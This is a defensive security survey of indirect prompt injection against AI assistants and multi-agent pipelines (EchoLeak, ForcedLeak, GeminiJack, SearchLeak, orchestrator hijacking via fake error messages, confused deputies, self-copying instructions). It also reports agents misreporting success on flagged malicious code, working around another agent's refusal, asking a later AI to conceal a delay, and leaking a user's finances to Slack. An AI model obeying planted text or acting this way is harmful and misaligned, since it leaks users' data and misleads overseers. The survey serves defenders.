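The classifier had to judge wording, and Ravia says there are few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier. The list of approved sites was an ordinary software rule that no wording could change, but it failed because one of the approved services would fetch an outside address on request.

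Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, though she did have to ask Copilot something that would make it retrieve the email. Aim Labs therefore wrote the email to match questions on many workplace subjects. The attacker could take anything in the prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation, but not files that Copilot hadn't retrieved.

Ravia calls the core problem an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text makes the model use internal data without the user's consent. This is another case of the confused deputy, but the narrower term is useful because it identifies something a defence can check. It is hard for a classifier to recognise an attack in an email that reads like ordinary business, but a system that tracks sources can check whether an outsider's email is determining what happens to an internal file.

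According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in the vulnerability database exploitDog under *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says that the problem is "fully mitigated", that customers need to do nothing and that nobody exploited it. It doesn't explain what changed. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages out of some Copilot answers, and say that it began removing certain links and images from incoming content. Those changes would break the attack path, but they wouldn't make the model better at distinguishing instructions from the contents of a document.

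EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is accurate because the product was real, but readers could take it to mean that the attack had victims. Its severity is also debatable, since Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

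The method was also less new than the publicity suggested. Willison describes it in a blog post as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of the earlier cases, a February 2024 flaw in Copilot itself, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The user still had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak required no click.

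### Similar attacks on other assistants

ForcedLeak, a vulnerability that the security firm Noma reported in July 2025, let attackers reach an AI agent through a public web form. It affected Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records, whose Web-to-Lead feature turns enquiries from a company's website into such records. Apostol (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* that an attacker could type instructions into the form, and the agent would read them when an employee later asked about the enquiry. The instructions reached the agent as a record in the company's own database, so a filter on incoming email would not have checked them.

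Salesforce responded by preventing agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to a statement in Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company also took back an expired domain that attackers could have used.

Noma also found GeminiJack, which affected Google's Gemini Enterprise. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes how an attacker could plant instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee's routine search retrieved the text, Gemini would run another search specified by the attacker, such as one for emails from the sales department, and put the results into an image address. This let the attacker target valuable data even if the employee's own search hadn't retrieved any.

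Google had a fix in place by November 2025, five months after Noma reported the problem. Noma wrote in a blog post that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content, but Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, told SC Media that Google hasn't disclosed how it works. No general solution to that confusion is known, so customers should assume the fix reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

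A year after EchoLeak, Copilot was vulnerable to a similar attack. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, describes a link to a genuine Microsoft page with a search request built into it. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the attacker's text as her own request, searched her mailbox and files, and put what it found into an image address. The browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing, but Microsoft's step for making such images harmless ran only once the answer was complete. As in EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing, passed the image request on. ThreatCluster, which collects security news, says that Microsoft patched the flaw in early June 2026 and that nobody had seen criminals use it.

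Data can also leave without an image or a link in the answer. In ShadowLeak, a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found in a request to the attacker's website. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the research service, so the user's browser and her company's monitoring might have no trace of it. In a 2026 case, the instructions reached Google's Gemini through a calendar invitation. Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* reports that Gemini created a new meeting and pasted private data into it, while telling the user only that she had a free slot.

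| Case | Source of the attacker's text | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | Email | Image in the answer |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce) | Public web form | Request to an outside address |
| GeminiJack (Google) | Email, invitation or shared document | Image in the answer |
| ShadowLeak (OpenAI) | Email | The agent's own web request |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft) | Link that the victim clicked | Image in the answer |
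| Gemini calendar (Google) | Calendar invitation | New calendar event |

Security researchers discovered all six, and none of the reports describes a theft by criminals. The cases are good evidence that assistants from different companies share the weakness, but they reveal little about how often anyone exploits it. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because an employee who lost data through EchoLeak would have seen only a broken image. The weakness has also recurred. In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded new findings by Capsule Security, which had used public forms to extract data from Agentforce again and from Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies issued patches.

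### Keeping outside text away from private files

Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant search only internal sources by default and read outside content only when the user asks for it. If an employee asks about the budget for a new office, the attacker's email stays out of the prompt. If she asks for a summary of that email, the assistant reads it without any internal files, so a planted instruction can leak little private data. The assistant should also start a fresh conversation for the summary, because her earlier messages may contain private data.

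The drawback is that some useful questions need both kinds of text. For example, an employee can't find out whether a supplier's quote matches the contract if the assistant can't read the two together. Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. That would allow the comparison, but the model may follow them anyway.

Separation also depends on knowing which text came from outside. In ForcedLeak the attacker's text was in a customer record, and in GeminiJack it could be in a shared document, so a record of each passage's origin has to follow it from one system to the next. Separation would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the attacker's text arrived as the employee's own request. Copilot could have prevented this by showing her the request and waiting for her to submit it.

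Reddy and Gujral rate eight controls against the steps of the EchoLeak attack. These ratings are best read as informed opinion, because the two ran no experiments and call the ratings theoretical, although in one passage they attribute them to "our tests".

### Blocking automatic links and images

A company whose assistant must read outside and internal text together can still make the internal data harder to send out. The simplest rule is to show web addresses as plain text and never load outside images in answers. Amazon fixed a similar leak in its Q Business assistant by not displaying links, according to *Trust No AI*. The rule is slightly inconvenient for users, but it works even if the model has followed every planted instruction.

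A list of approved sites is a weaker version of this rule. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past such a list through a Microsoft service that fetched any address it received. Varonis advises companies to check their lists for similar services. It also recommends cleaning an answer as the browser displays it, because cleaning the finished text came too late in SearchLeak.

Blocking images would not have stopped ShadowLeak or the Gemini calendar attack. An agent that can browse needs limits on the addresses it can visit, and the company that runs the agent has to enforce them because the requests start on the company's servers. An agent can also leak data through calendar entries, shared documents and support tickets if an outsider can read them. A team should check who can see what each of the assistant's tools writes.

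### Checking permissions before the search

A perfect permission check would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee had the right to read everything Copilot retrieved for her. Permission checks are meant to stop people from retrieving documents they have no right to read.

Suppose Amina works in personnel and Ben works in sales. The company's documents include a salary file that only personnel staff may open and a handbook that everyone may open. Both ask the assistant what a regional manager earns. The system should identify the user, look up which documents that person may open and search only those. Amina's search covers both documents and finds the salary. Ben's search covers only the handbook, which explains pay grades without giving figures. The model cannot reveal the salary to Ben because it doesn't receive the salary file when answering him.

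Now suppose the assistant searches with its own account, which can open everything, and a filter checks the answer before Ben sees it. The model reads the salary file and tells Ben that a regional manager earns about twice as much as he does. Ben knows his own pay, so he can estimate the manager's. A filter that looks for salary figures or sentences copied from the file would not catch this. If the prompt also contained a planted instruction, an agent with a browsing tool might send the salary to an attacker before the filter ran.

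The system could instead remove forbidden passages after the search but before the model reads them. This protects the salary if the check works, but it can make the answer worse. If the five best matches all come from personnel files, the model receives no passages, even though the handbook may have ranked sixth. Searching only the permitted documents avoids this.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, concludes that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a result by Namboothiri in which systems that checked permissions only after retrieving passages exposed unauthorised context in 86.1 percent of basic queries. This figure measures exposed context rather than leaked answers, so it doesn't mean that users would learn private information that often.

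An early check still has gaps. *Permit* (2026) notes that such controls typically work on whole documents or fields. If Ben may open the sales budget and one line gives his manager's salary, a document-level check will let that line through. The system also needs up-to-date permissions. If Amina moves to another department but the search index keeps its old record of her access, she can still read salaries through the assistant after losing the right to open the file.

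Some researchers use a language model to decide who may see which documents, which could help where a company has never labelled its documents properly. This approach isn't yet accurate enough to replace fixed rules. *ARBITER* (2025) reached 85 percent accuracy on invented roles and documents, and its developers acknowledge that it isn't ready for use. Another confidentiality filter in the survey caught only 74 percent of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

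Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead adjust the model's internal activations to match the user's permissions. Their method reduced violations by up to 86.5 percent. At best, a system that had broken the rules in 20 of every 100 answers would still break them in about 3. The method could be a useful second layer for a budget with one sensitive line, but a fixed check can keep the salary file from Ben every time.

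### Permissions that are too broad, and restrictions that fail

Even an early check only enforces the permissions the company set. If someone shared the salary file with all staff by mistake, Ben could already open it, but he probably didn't know it existed. The assistant will find it as soon as he asks about pay. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* notes that small teams often put off fixing overshared libraries and old links because these tended to go unnoticed until someone searched for them.

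Broad permissions also make a planted instruction more damaging because, as Varonis notes, Copilot works with everything the user can open. According to Ravia, companies could do nothing to prevent EchoLeak. But a company that gave employees access only to the files they needed would have had less data at risk.

A software bug can also bypass a restriction that the company has set correctly. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite company policies meant to stop it from processing them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*.

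This failure happened in live use, with no attacker involved. It was narrower than the headlines imply, because the reports concern users' own folders and do not show that one employee could read another's mail. The danger was that messages the company had tried to keep out of Copilot could enter a prompt, where a planted instruction might reach them. A company can catch such errors by placing a harmless test document behind each restriction and regularly asking the assistant about it.

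### Recovering text from stored vectors

The vectors in a retrieval system's database can reveal the text they came from, but a company might protect them less carefully than the original documents because they look like meaningless numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) recovered text from vectors with a method called Vec2Text. It starts with a guess at the text and converts the guess into a vector, using the same embedding model that produced the stored vector. A second model, trained for the purpose, uses the difference between the two vectors to rewrite the guess so that its vector is closer to the stored one. If the stored vector is (0.9, 0.4) and the guess gives (0.7, 0.6), the difference is (0.2, −0.2). The process repeats until the two vectors nearly match. In one example from the paper, the method recovered the text perfectly after four rounds.

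In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted the method to two current commercial embedding models. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. Ignoring differences in capitals and spacing, they recovered the exact text of 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones from embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

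A text of 80 characters is about 15 words, and many systems store much longer passages, which are probably harder to recover word for word. But an exact match is a strict test, because a reconstruction with one wrong word counts as a failure even if it reveals the patient's diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes also tested only one version of the attack, and they warn that their results do not measure how often sensitive details leak. Other attacks may do better. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that combines several related vectors, which could suit a database where neighbouring passages come from the same document.

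To recover text from vectors, an attacker needs a copy of the vectors and usually some access to the embedding model. In many retrieval systems, the database also holds the original passages for the language model to read, so an attacker who got the vectors wouldn't need to reconstruct the text. Text recovery matters most when a company keeps its documents on its own servers and sends only the vectors to an outside provider, assuming the provider can't read them.

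Disguising the vectors is difficult. One proposal is to multiply them all by a secret number. With a secret of 7, the vector (0.9, 0.4) becomes (6.3, 2.8), but dividing either vector by its own length gives (0.91, 0.41), because both point in the same direction. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) therefore dismisses this defence as having no practical effect. Adding random noise hides some of the text, but the search relies on the same numbers, so enough noise to stop a thief may also make the system retrieve the wrong passages. It is safer to give the vector database the same access limits as the most confidential document in it, and to delete a document's vectors whenever the company deletes the document.

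## Multi-agent pipelines: how a compromise passes between agents

EchoLeak worked because the same assistant read a stranger's email and could also get data out. A company might try to prevent this by having one agent read outside email and another open private files. This protects the files only if the first agent can't influence the second, and in most pipelines it can, because it passes its results to the second agent.

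### Three layouts

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. A reader extracts the details from emailed invoices, a checker compares them with the contract, and a payer sends the money. The company could arrange them in three ways.

In a *chain*, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order. The payer never receives the supplier's email, only a message from the checker that invoice 212 is approved for $4,000. The payer treats this result as an instruction.

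With an *orchestrator and workers*, a central agent gives each worker a task and reads the reply. The replies are meant as information, but the orchestrator uses them to choose the next task. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish data, such as the amount on an invoice, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. A team that checks the amounts may not think to check an error message, even though it can change which agent acts next.

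In an *open network*, any agent can message any other, sometimes including other companies' agents. Each agent has to work out for itself whether a message is a fact, a request or neither.

| Layout | Where output becomes an instruction | Who a bad message can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | At every handover | The next agent, then the rest in order |
| Orchestrator and workers | When the orchestrator acts on a worker's report | The orchestrator, and through it any worker |
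| Open network | Whenever an agent acts on a message | Any agent that accepts messages from the sender |

A bad influence doesn't necessarily weaken as it passes through more agents. *ValueFlow* (2026) told only the first agent in a three-agent writing pipeline, the planner, to hold a particular value strongly. The later agents' text endorsed the value almost as strongly as the plan did. This is partly expected, because their job was to carry out the plan.

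### Hijacking the orchestrator

Triedman and colleagues exploited the metadata. In the simplest version of their attack, a user asks the system to open a file or web page that an attacker wrote. The agent that reads it returns the contents, which imitate an error message and suggest a next step. The orchestrator treats this as an ordinary error report and has an agent that can run code carry out that step. The code then gives the attacker control of the computer.

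The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from OpenAI and Google. They used two wordings of the user's request and three false error messages, and ran each combination ten times. When the attack was on a web page, average success rates for the five orchestration methods ranged from 45 to 64 percent. At least one of these averages is wrong, because the paper gives rates of 60 to 100 percent for the four models under AutoGen's fixed-order method but an average of 58 percent. The individual rates still support the main finding.

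A model's refusals were a poor guide to the system's behaviour. Systems using GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but they ran it between 58 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the orchestration method, when the same request was presented as a false error on a web page.

In several runs, the attack succeeded even though an agent recognised the danger. One coding agent added warnings to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then had the code run. A refusal protects the system only if the other agents can't work around it. In another run, the coding agent refused, but a file-reading agent wrote the code instead, with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it.

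The false error is text planted in content that an agent reads, so it fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues nevertheless present this as a new kind of attack, because three older injection templates succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in the same systems. Text resembling the system's own reports worked far better than explicit instructions. All the models in the study have since been superseded.

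### False reports in Claude Code and Codex

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, ran a related test on two current products, Claude Code and Codex. Both can hand a search to a cheaper model, called a sub-agent, and use its report. The researchers wrote 180 questions about invented events and put the answers in a store of files, then added forged records that gave false answers. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

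The strong models were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheaper ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often the system accepted the false answer.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads them alone | Strong model delegates to the cheaper one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1% | 12% | 11% |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1% | 76% | 42% |
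| Claude Code, false correction notice | 17% | Not tested | 71% |
| Codex, false expert note | 0% | 32% | 24% |
| Codex, several forgeries together | 55% | Not tested | 68% |
| Codex, false correction notice | 96% | Not tested | 100% |

The cheaper model, rather than delegation itself, caused most of the damage, partly by leaving out what made the forgery suspicious. When the strong model delegated to a copy of itself, it accepted the expert note in none of 180 cases in Claude Code and one of 180 in Codex. With several forgeries together, Opus 5 noticed the missing reference line every time it read the files itself, but Haiku's report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus still accepted the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases, and in 54 of the 84 where the report didn't mention the problem. This comparison doesn't prove that the omission caused the errors, because nobody controlled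 what Haiku reported.

The paper's title overstates its results. In the second row of the table, the combined system did much better than Haiku alone, so Opus was filtering out some of the errors. According to the abstract, strong models reading the files themselves made almost no errors in over 1,000 trials, but this count includes only the forgeries they handled well. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the false correction notice nearly every time, even with no weaker model involved. When the researchers removed both signs of forgery from that notice, Opus 5 accepted it almost every time too.

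Wang and Mannby also forced the orchestrator to delegate, by removing its file tools in Claude Code and by instructing it to delegate in Codex. In ordinary use it could open a suspicious file itself, so the real error rate depends on how often it does. The attack didn't work in a code repository, where checking the original takes a single search.

Attacks that gave the AI explicit instructions failed everywhere the researchers tried them. This is an improvement on the older experiments, but a pipeline that resists such instructions can still act on a false report. If the company's reader agent falsely reports that a supplier has changed its bank account, the payment agent may send the money even though no one gave it an improper instruction.

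### Getting a more privileged agent to act

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user without access to that folder asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to the file and no way to check whether the user did.

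In a pipeline, the confused deputy is often an agent that trusts other agents. The payer may check that a request came from the checker, which is authorised to request payments, but that check doesn't detect that the wording came from a supplier's email.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the problem on an investment assistant it had built. Customers could talk only to the orchestrator, which passed their requests to a news agent and a stock agent. But if a customer named one of those agents, the orchestrator typically forwarded the request to it. This let the customer get the news agent to read pages on an internal network that the customer could not reach directly. The attacks worked on versions built with two different frameworks, so the fault was probably in the assistant's design.

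Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models are more willing to run malicious software when another agent asks. They compared three routes for the same malicious command, using 18 models that were available in July 2025:

| How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| A user typed it | 17 of 18 |
| The agent retrieved it in a document | 15 of 18 |
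| Another agent retrieved it and passed it on | 18 of 18 |

These figures count the models that were vulnerable. The researchers ran each of six prompts up to three times and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded, so the figures don't show how often attempts succeed. Even so, the route made a difference for some models. Meta's Llama 4 refused the command when it came from a user or a document but ran it when it came from another agent.

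Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment changed more than the sender. The second agent's only job was to run whatever it received. It also got the bare command, while the other two routes wrapped the command in pressing language that could have raised suspicion. Wang and Mannby found evidence against this conclusion. The same false report persuaded models 85 percent of the time when it came from a sub-agent they had called, but only 46 percent when it came as a message from a fellow agent. Whether a model trusts a message seems to depend on whether it looks like the answer to a task the model has set.

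The second agent's tools also mattered. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three models with a tool that could only check whether another computer was reachable. The attack through a second agent now failed on all three, because that agent kept only the computer's address. The direct and retrieved attacks still worked. The attack through a second agent succeeded on all three again when the tool was a file-search program with an option to run other programs. A tool that sounds harmless may therefore need its options removed before an agent gets it.

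### The ServiceNow finding

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and internal requests. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that secures business software, described how an employee with few permissions could use its AI agents against a colleague with many:

1. The employee writes an instruction in the text of a ticket, which he is allowed to edit.
2. An administrator asks an agent to handle the ticket. This agent can do little by itself.
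3. The agent reads the instruction and looks for another agent that can carry it out.
4. The second agent copies or changes records that the employee has no right to touch.

The last step worked because the agents acted with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's default settings made the third step possible by putting agents in the same team and letting them find one another. A company could therefore have created this path without deciding that the two agents should work together.

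AppOmni reported that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. No code was malfunctioning, but a default that lets any agent recruit any other is a poor choice for software that holds personnel and security records. AppOmni advised customers to require human supervision for powerful agents and to divide agents into separate teams by task. AppOmni demonstrated the attack but did not describe any theft.

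### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted instruction can also tell the agent that reads it to repeat the instruction in its next message. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this on pipelines of older models and found that self-copying instructions did better than ordinary ones in most scenarios. According to Triedman and colleagues' summary, self-copying instructions led to harmful actions such as data theft more than 80 percent of the time with GPT-4o.

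The layout determines how far such an instruction spreads. If each agent in a chain has an 80 percent chance of passing it on, it survives three handovers about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). In an open network, the average number of new agents that each infected one converts is:

new infections = agents messaged × chance that each one follows the instruction

If each infected agent messages five others and one in ten recipients follows the instruction, each infected agent infects 0.5 others on average and the spread dies out. If three in ten follow it, the average is 1.5 and the number of infected agents grows until few are left to infect. Making the models modestly less likely to follow the instruction, or limiting how many others an agent can message, can therefore stop an infection before it reaches most of the agents.

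Lupinacci and colleagues object that the spread in the 2024 experiments depended partly on the surrounding environment, not only on messages between agents. The results are also old. Wang and Mannby did not test self-copying text, but an instruction that copies itself has to overcome the same resistance that stopped the plain instructions in their tests. However, Codex did something similar to self-copying in NVIDIA's 2025 experiment, when it wrote its own request that the next AI not mention a planted delay. An attacker may not need exact copies if an agent will pass on an instruction's purpose in its own words.

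### False identities and claimed skills

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps agents from different companies find each other. Each agent publishes a description of itself and its skills, which other agents use to decide whether to send it work. An attacker can falsely present an agent as the company's own checker, or give the agent's true name but falsely claim that it is excellent at checking invoices.

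The two lies need different defences. A digital signature can prove who issued a description, which exposes the false checker. Because a signature doesn't show how well an agent does its job, the company also has to test the agent or restrict work to suppliers it has approved. The description may also contain instructions to the model, as in MCP tool poisoning.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list an open message channel and weak authentication as the typical conditions for attacks between agents. Unit 42 adds that an attacker who steals an agent's credentials can pose as that agent with a genuine signature. These warnings are reasonable, but they come from threat lists, not measurements. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents based on Google's A2A samples. It used injected prompts on small, older models, so it is weak evidence about how current agents would respond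 to an impostor.

### A leak with no attacker

Shane Mac, chief executive of the start-up XMTP Labs, used two agents from Grok Bot, a service SpaceXAI launched in August 2026. His "Personal CFO" agent had read-only access to his bank accounts and sent him summaries. His "Chief of Staff" agent was connected to his company's Slack account. In October his bank balances, the costs of a house project and his regular bills appeared in a company Slack channel. Colleagues could see them for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, which relays a report from the German technology site t3n.

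The finance agent had no access to Slack, but it could communicate with the agent that did. Accounts differ on what went wrong next. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* reports that an agent confused chat groups with similar names, and quotes Mac as saying that it "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute reports that the second agent saw the title "CFO" and decided the executives' channel was a sensible place to post, and that Mac said nobody had prompted this. Both could be partly right if Mac asked for a summary without clearly saying where to send it. The only explanation from inside the system is the agent's own, which is not reliable evidence of why it acted.

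Mac believed that he had kept his personal and work agents separate, but he had separated only their connections. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) states that a user's bots share one computer in the cloud, and Financial Express' *Grok Bot can see, click and type* adds that they share logins, files and browser sessions and can hand each other tasks. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects the leak to the shared computer.

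Read-only access stopped the finance agent from spending Mac's money, but it didn't keep his balances private once another agent could publish them. A team that modelled threats to either agent alone would have missed this, so a team has to trace paths between agents as well as between one agent's tools.

Mac disconnected his personal accounts, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. Agents also coordinated without injected instructions from outside in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That case was far more serious, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack during a test.

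### When a second agent catches the error

The argument that more agents mean more checks, common among people who build pipelines, depends on the agents checking independently. If the reader misses a forged invoice 20 percent of the time and the checker misses it 10 percent of the time, only 2 percent should get past both, provided the checker examines the invoice independently. A checker that sees only the reader's summary, which states that the invoice is genuine, has little left to check.

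Wang and Mannby tested this in a simulation where an attacker first persuaded a worker of a false answer. The worker then reported to one of five strong models, which wrote the final answer without seeing the original record. The strong models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. They had nothing to check the report against, so this hardly shows poor judgement. When the researchers gave them the record, none of the five gave a wrong answer, even though the worker was still wrong.

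They also tried several checks in a working coding product, with 40 runs of each:

| Check | Runs that accepted the false answer |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| The sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 |
| A sceptical verifier, told that the files may be unreliable | 1 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

All three checks helped, but the differences between them are too small to rank them. The warning worked better here than in Dahal and Xiong's retrieval tests, where it backfired. A company that relies on its agents' scepticism should also test how often they reject genuine records.

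Rereading the original documents uses up some of the money that delegation was meant to save. For the invoice pipeline, it would be reasonable to let cheap agents sort and summarise the mail, and have a strong model read the original invoice and contract before any payment above a set amount. The strong model still can't detect a perfect forgery, as the results without the two signs showed. The company should confirm any change of bank details with the supplier through a phone number it already has.

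### Messages, permissions and the user's authority

*Authenticated messages* carry a digital signature that proves which agent sent them and that nobody has changed them on the way. This stops an impostor from sending the payer a message in the checker's name. It doesn't help when the real checker passes on something false, which is what happened in most of the cases above. In the Bankr theft, too, the order did come from Grok's account.

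Lee and Tiwari proposed a weaker measure, tagging each message an agent writes so that the next agent doesn't mistake it for the user's words. Combined with other defences, tagging significantly reduced infections in their tests. But a tag, like other labels in a prompt, can't replace a signature that ordinary software checks.

*Per-agent permissions* limit what each agent can do and who can send it requests. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a six-agent pipeline for analysing financial documents, in which every agent has a role, a set of permitted tools and a list of agents that may send it messages. In the invoice pipeline, the payer would accept messages only from the checker, so the reader could not message it directly.

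A list of permitted senders gives much less protection in a system with an orchestrator, because the orchestrator can message every agent and may relay what a worker tells it. The company can reduce this risk by restricting what a message may contain. If the payer accepts only an invoice number and an amount, and looks up the account number in the supplier register, a message to the payer cannot carry a planted sentence. This makes the system less flexible, because the checker can no longer explain an unusual case to the payer and has to refer it to a person.

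*Carrying the user's authority* means attaching a record of the original user's identity and rights to every request, however many agents pass it on. The tool that acts on the request then checks that record instead of the last agent's permissions. Hardy's compiler lacked this check. It would also have prevented another of Unit 42's attacks, in which a customer got the investment assistant's database tool to reveal someone else's portfolio. The tool could have compared the portfolio's owner with the logged-in customer, regardless of how the request was worded.

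The ServiceNow case shows that this is not enough when the user is powerful. The agents did carry the user's authority, and the user was an administrator who could do almost anything. The record therefore has to state the task as well, much as an AP2 mandate names a shop and an amount. The permitted actions are those that satisfy three limits at once:

permitted = the user's rights ∩ what the task requires ∩ the agent's own permissions

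Suppose a finance manager, who is allowed to pay up to $10,000 and edit the supplier register, asks the pipeline to pay invoice 212 for $4,000. The payer agent can make payments but can't edit the register. The only action allowed by the manager's permissions, the agent's permissions and the request is a payment of up to $4,000 for that invoice. In ServiceNow's case, a recorded task of "categorise this ticket" would have stopped the second agent from changing other records, even when acting for an administrator.

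Ordinary software must record the task when the user makes the request, before any agent reads outside text. If the orchestrator records it later, a planted instruction can widen the task first. Recording the task in advance is easy for a request like paying one invoice, but much harder for "sort out the supplier problems this week", because nobody can tell which actions it will require. For open requests, the pipeline can start with permission only to read and request the manager's approval for each new kind of action.

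## Ranking the attack vectors in each setting

A company that cannot fix everything at once has to decide which attack vectors to deal with first. Security reports often call one vector "dominant", which can mean that defenders see it most often, that it succeeds most often when tried, or that it causes the largest losses.

For the expense agent, the most frequent, the most successful and the most damaging attacks could come through three different vectors. Strangers can email it hundreds of false claims a year, because sending an email costs nothing, and nearly all of those claims will fail. A false entry in the agent's memory is harder to plant but more likely to work, as Patlan and colleagues found in tests on trading tasks. Someone who took over the payment tool's supplier could redirect every payment until the company noticed, although this may never happen. The clerk who reads the mailbox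 would probably rank false claims first, while a tester would put false memories first and an insurer would put the supplier first.

Most published figures are about success, because researchers can measure it without waiting for criminals.

### Contest results for three types of agent

The main comparison between types of agent comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, and reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026). The contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker could write one piece of the material it read, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its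 final reply gave no sign of it. For example, an attack on an agent checking for urgent emails succeeded only if the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

About 3 percent of attack attempts succeeded. The rate ranged across models from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Type of agent | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
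|---|---|---|
| Tool use (shopping, health care, finance, home automation and others) | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use (the agent clicks and types on a screen) | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

This order is less certain than the precise figures make it seem. The computer-use figure excludes three of the 13 models because they cannot process images. The paper states that tool use was the weakest setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but it also gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher rate for computer use (16.2 percent) than for tool use (8.9 percent). The paper's narrow margins of error appear to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, although a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

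The categories also don't match the four settings. "Tool use" combines finance with home automation, so 4.82 percent is not a rate for payment agents alone. The contest had no category for systems that only answer questions from documents or for multi-agent pipelines.

Hiding the attack matters more in some settings than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the concealment test in about half of those. Someone who steals cryptocurrency may not care whether the owner finds out a minute later, so the 16 percent is closer to the thief's chance of success. Someone who plants a backdoor in a company's software needs to hide it, because the company would remove any backdoor it found.

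Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which is reasonable for an outsider's first attempt. An attacker who already has a working text will do much better, since the rates also include failed drafts by people of every skill level. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the other models.

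Attacks that worked only on weak models rarely beat strong ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses this asymmetry. Attackers therefore have good reason to develop their text against the most robust model they can use and then try it on other models.

### Indirect injection against direct injection

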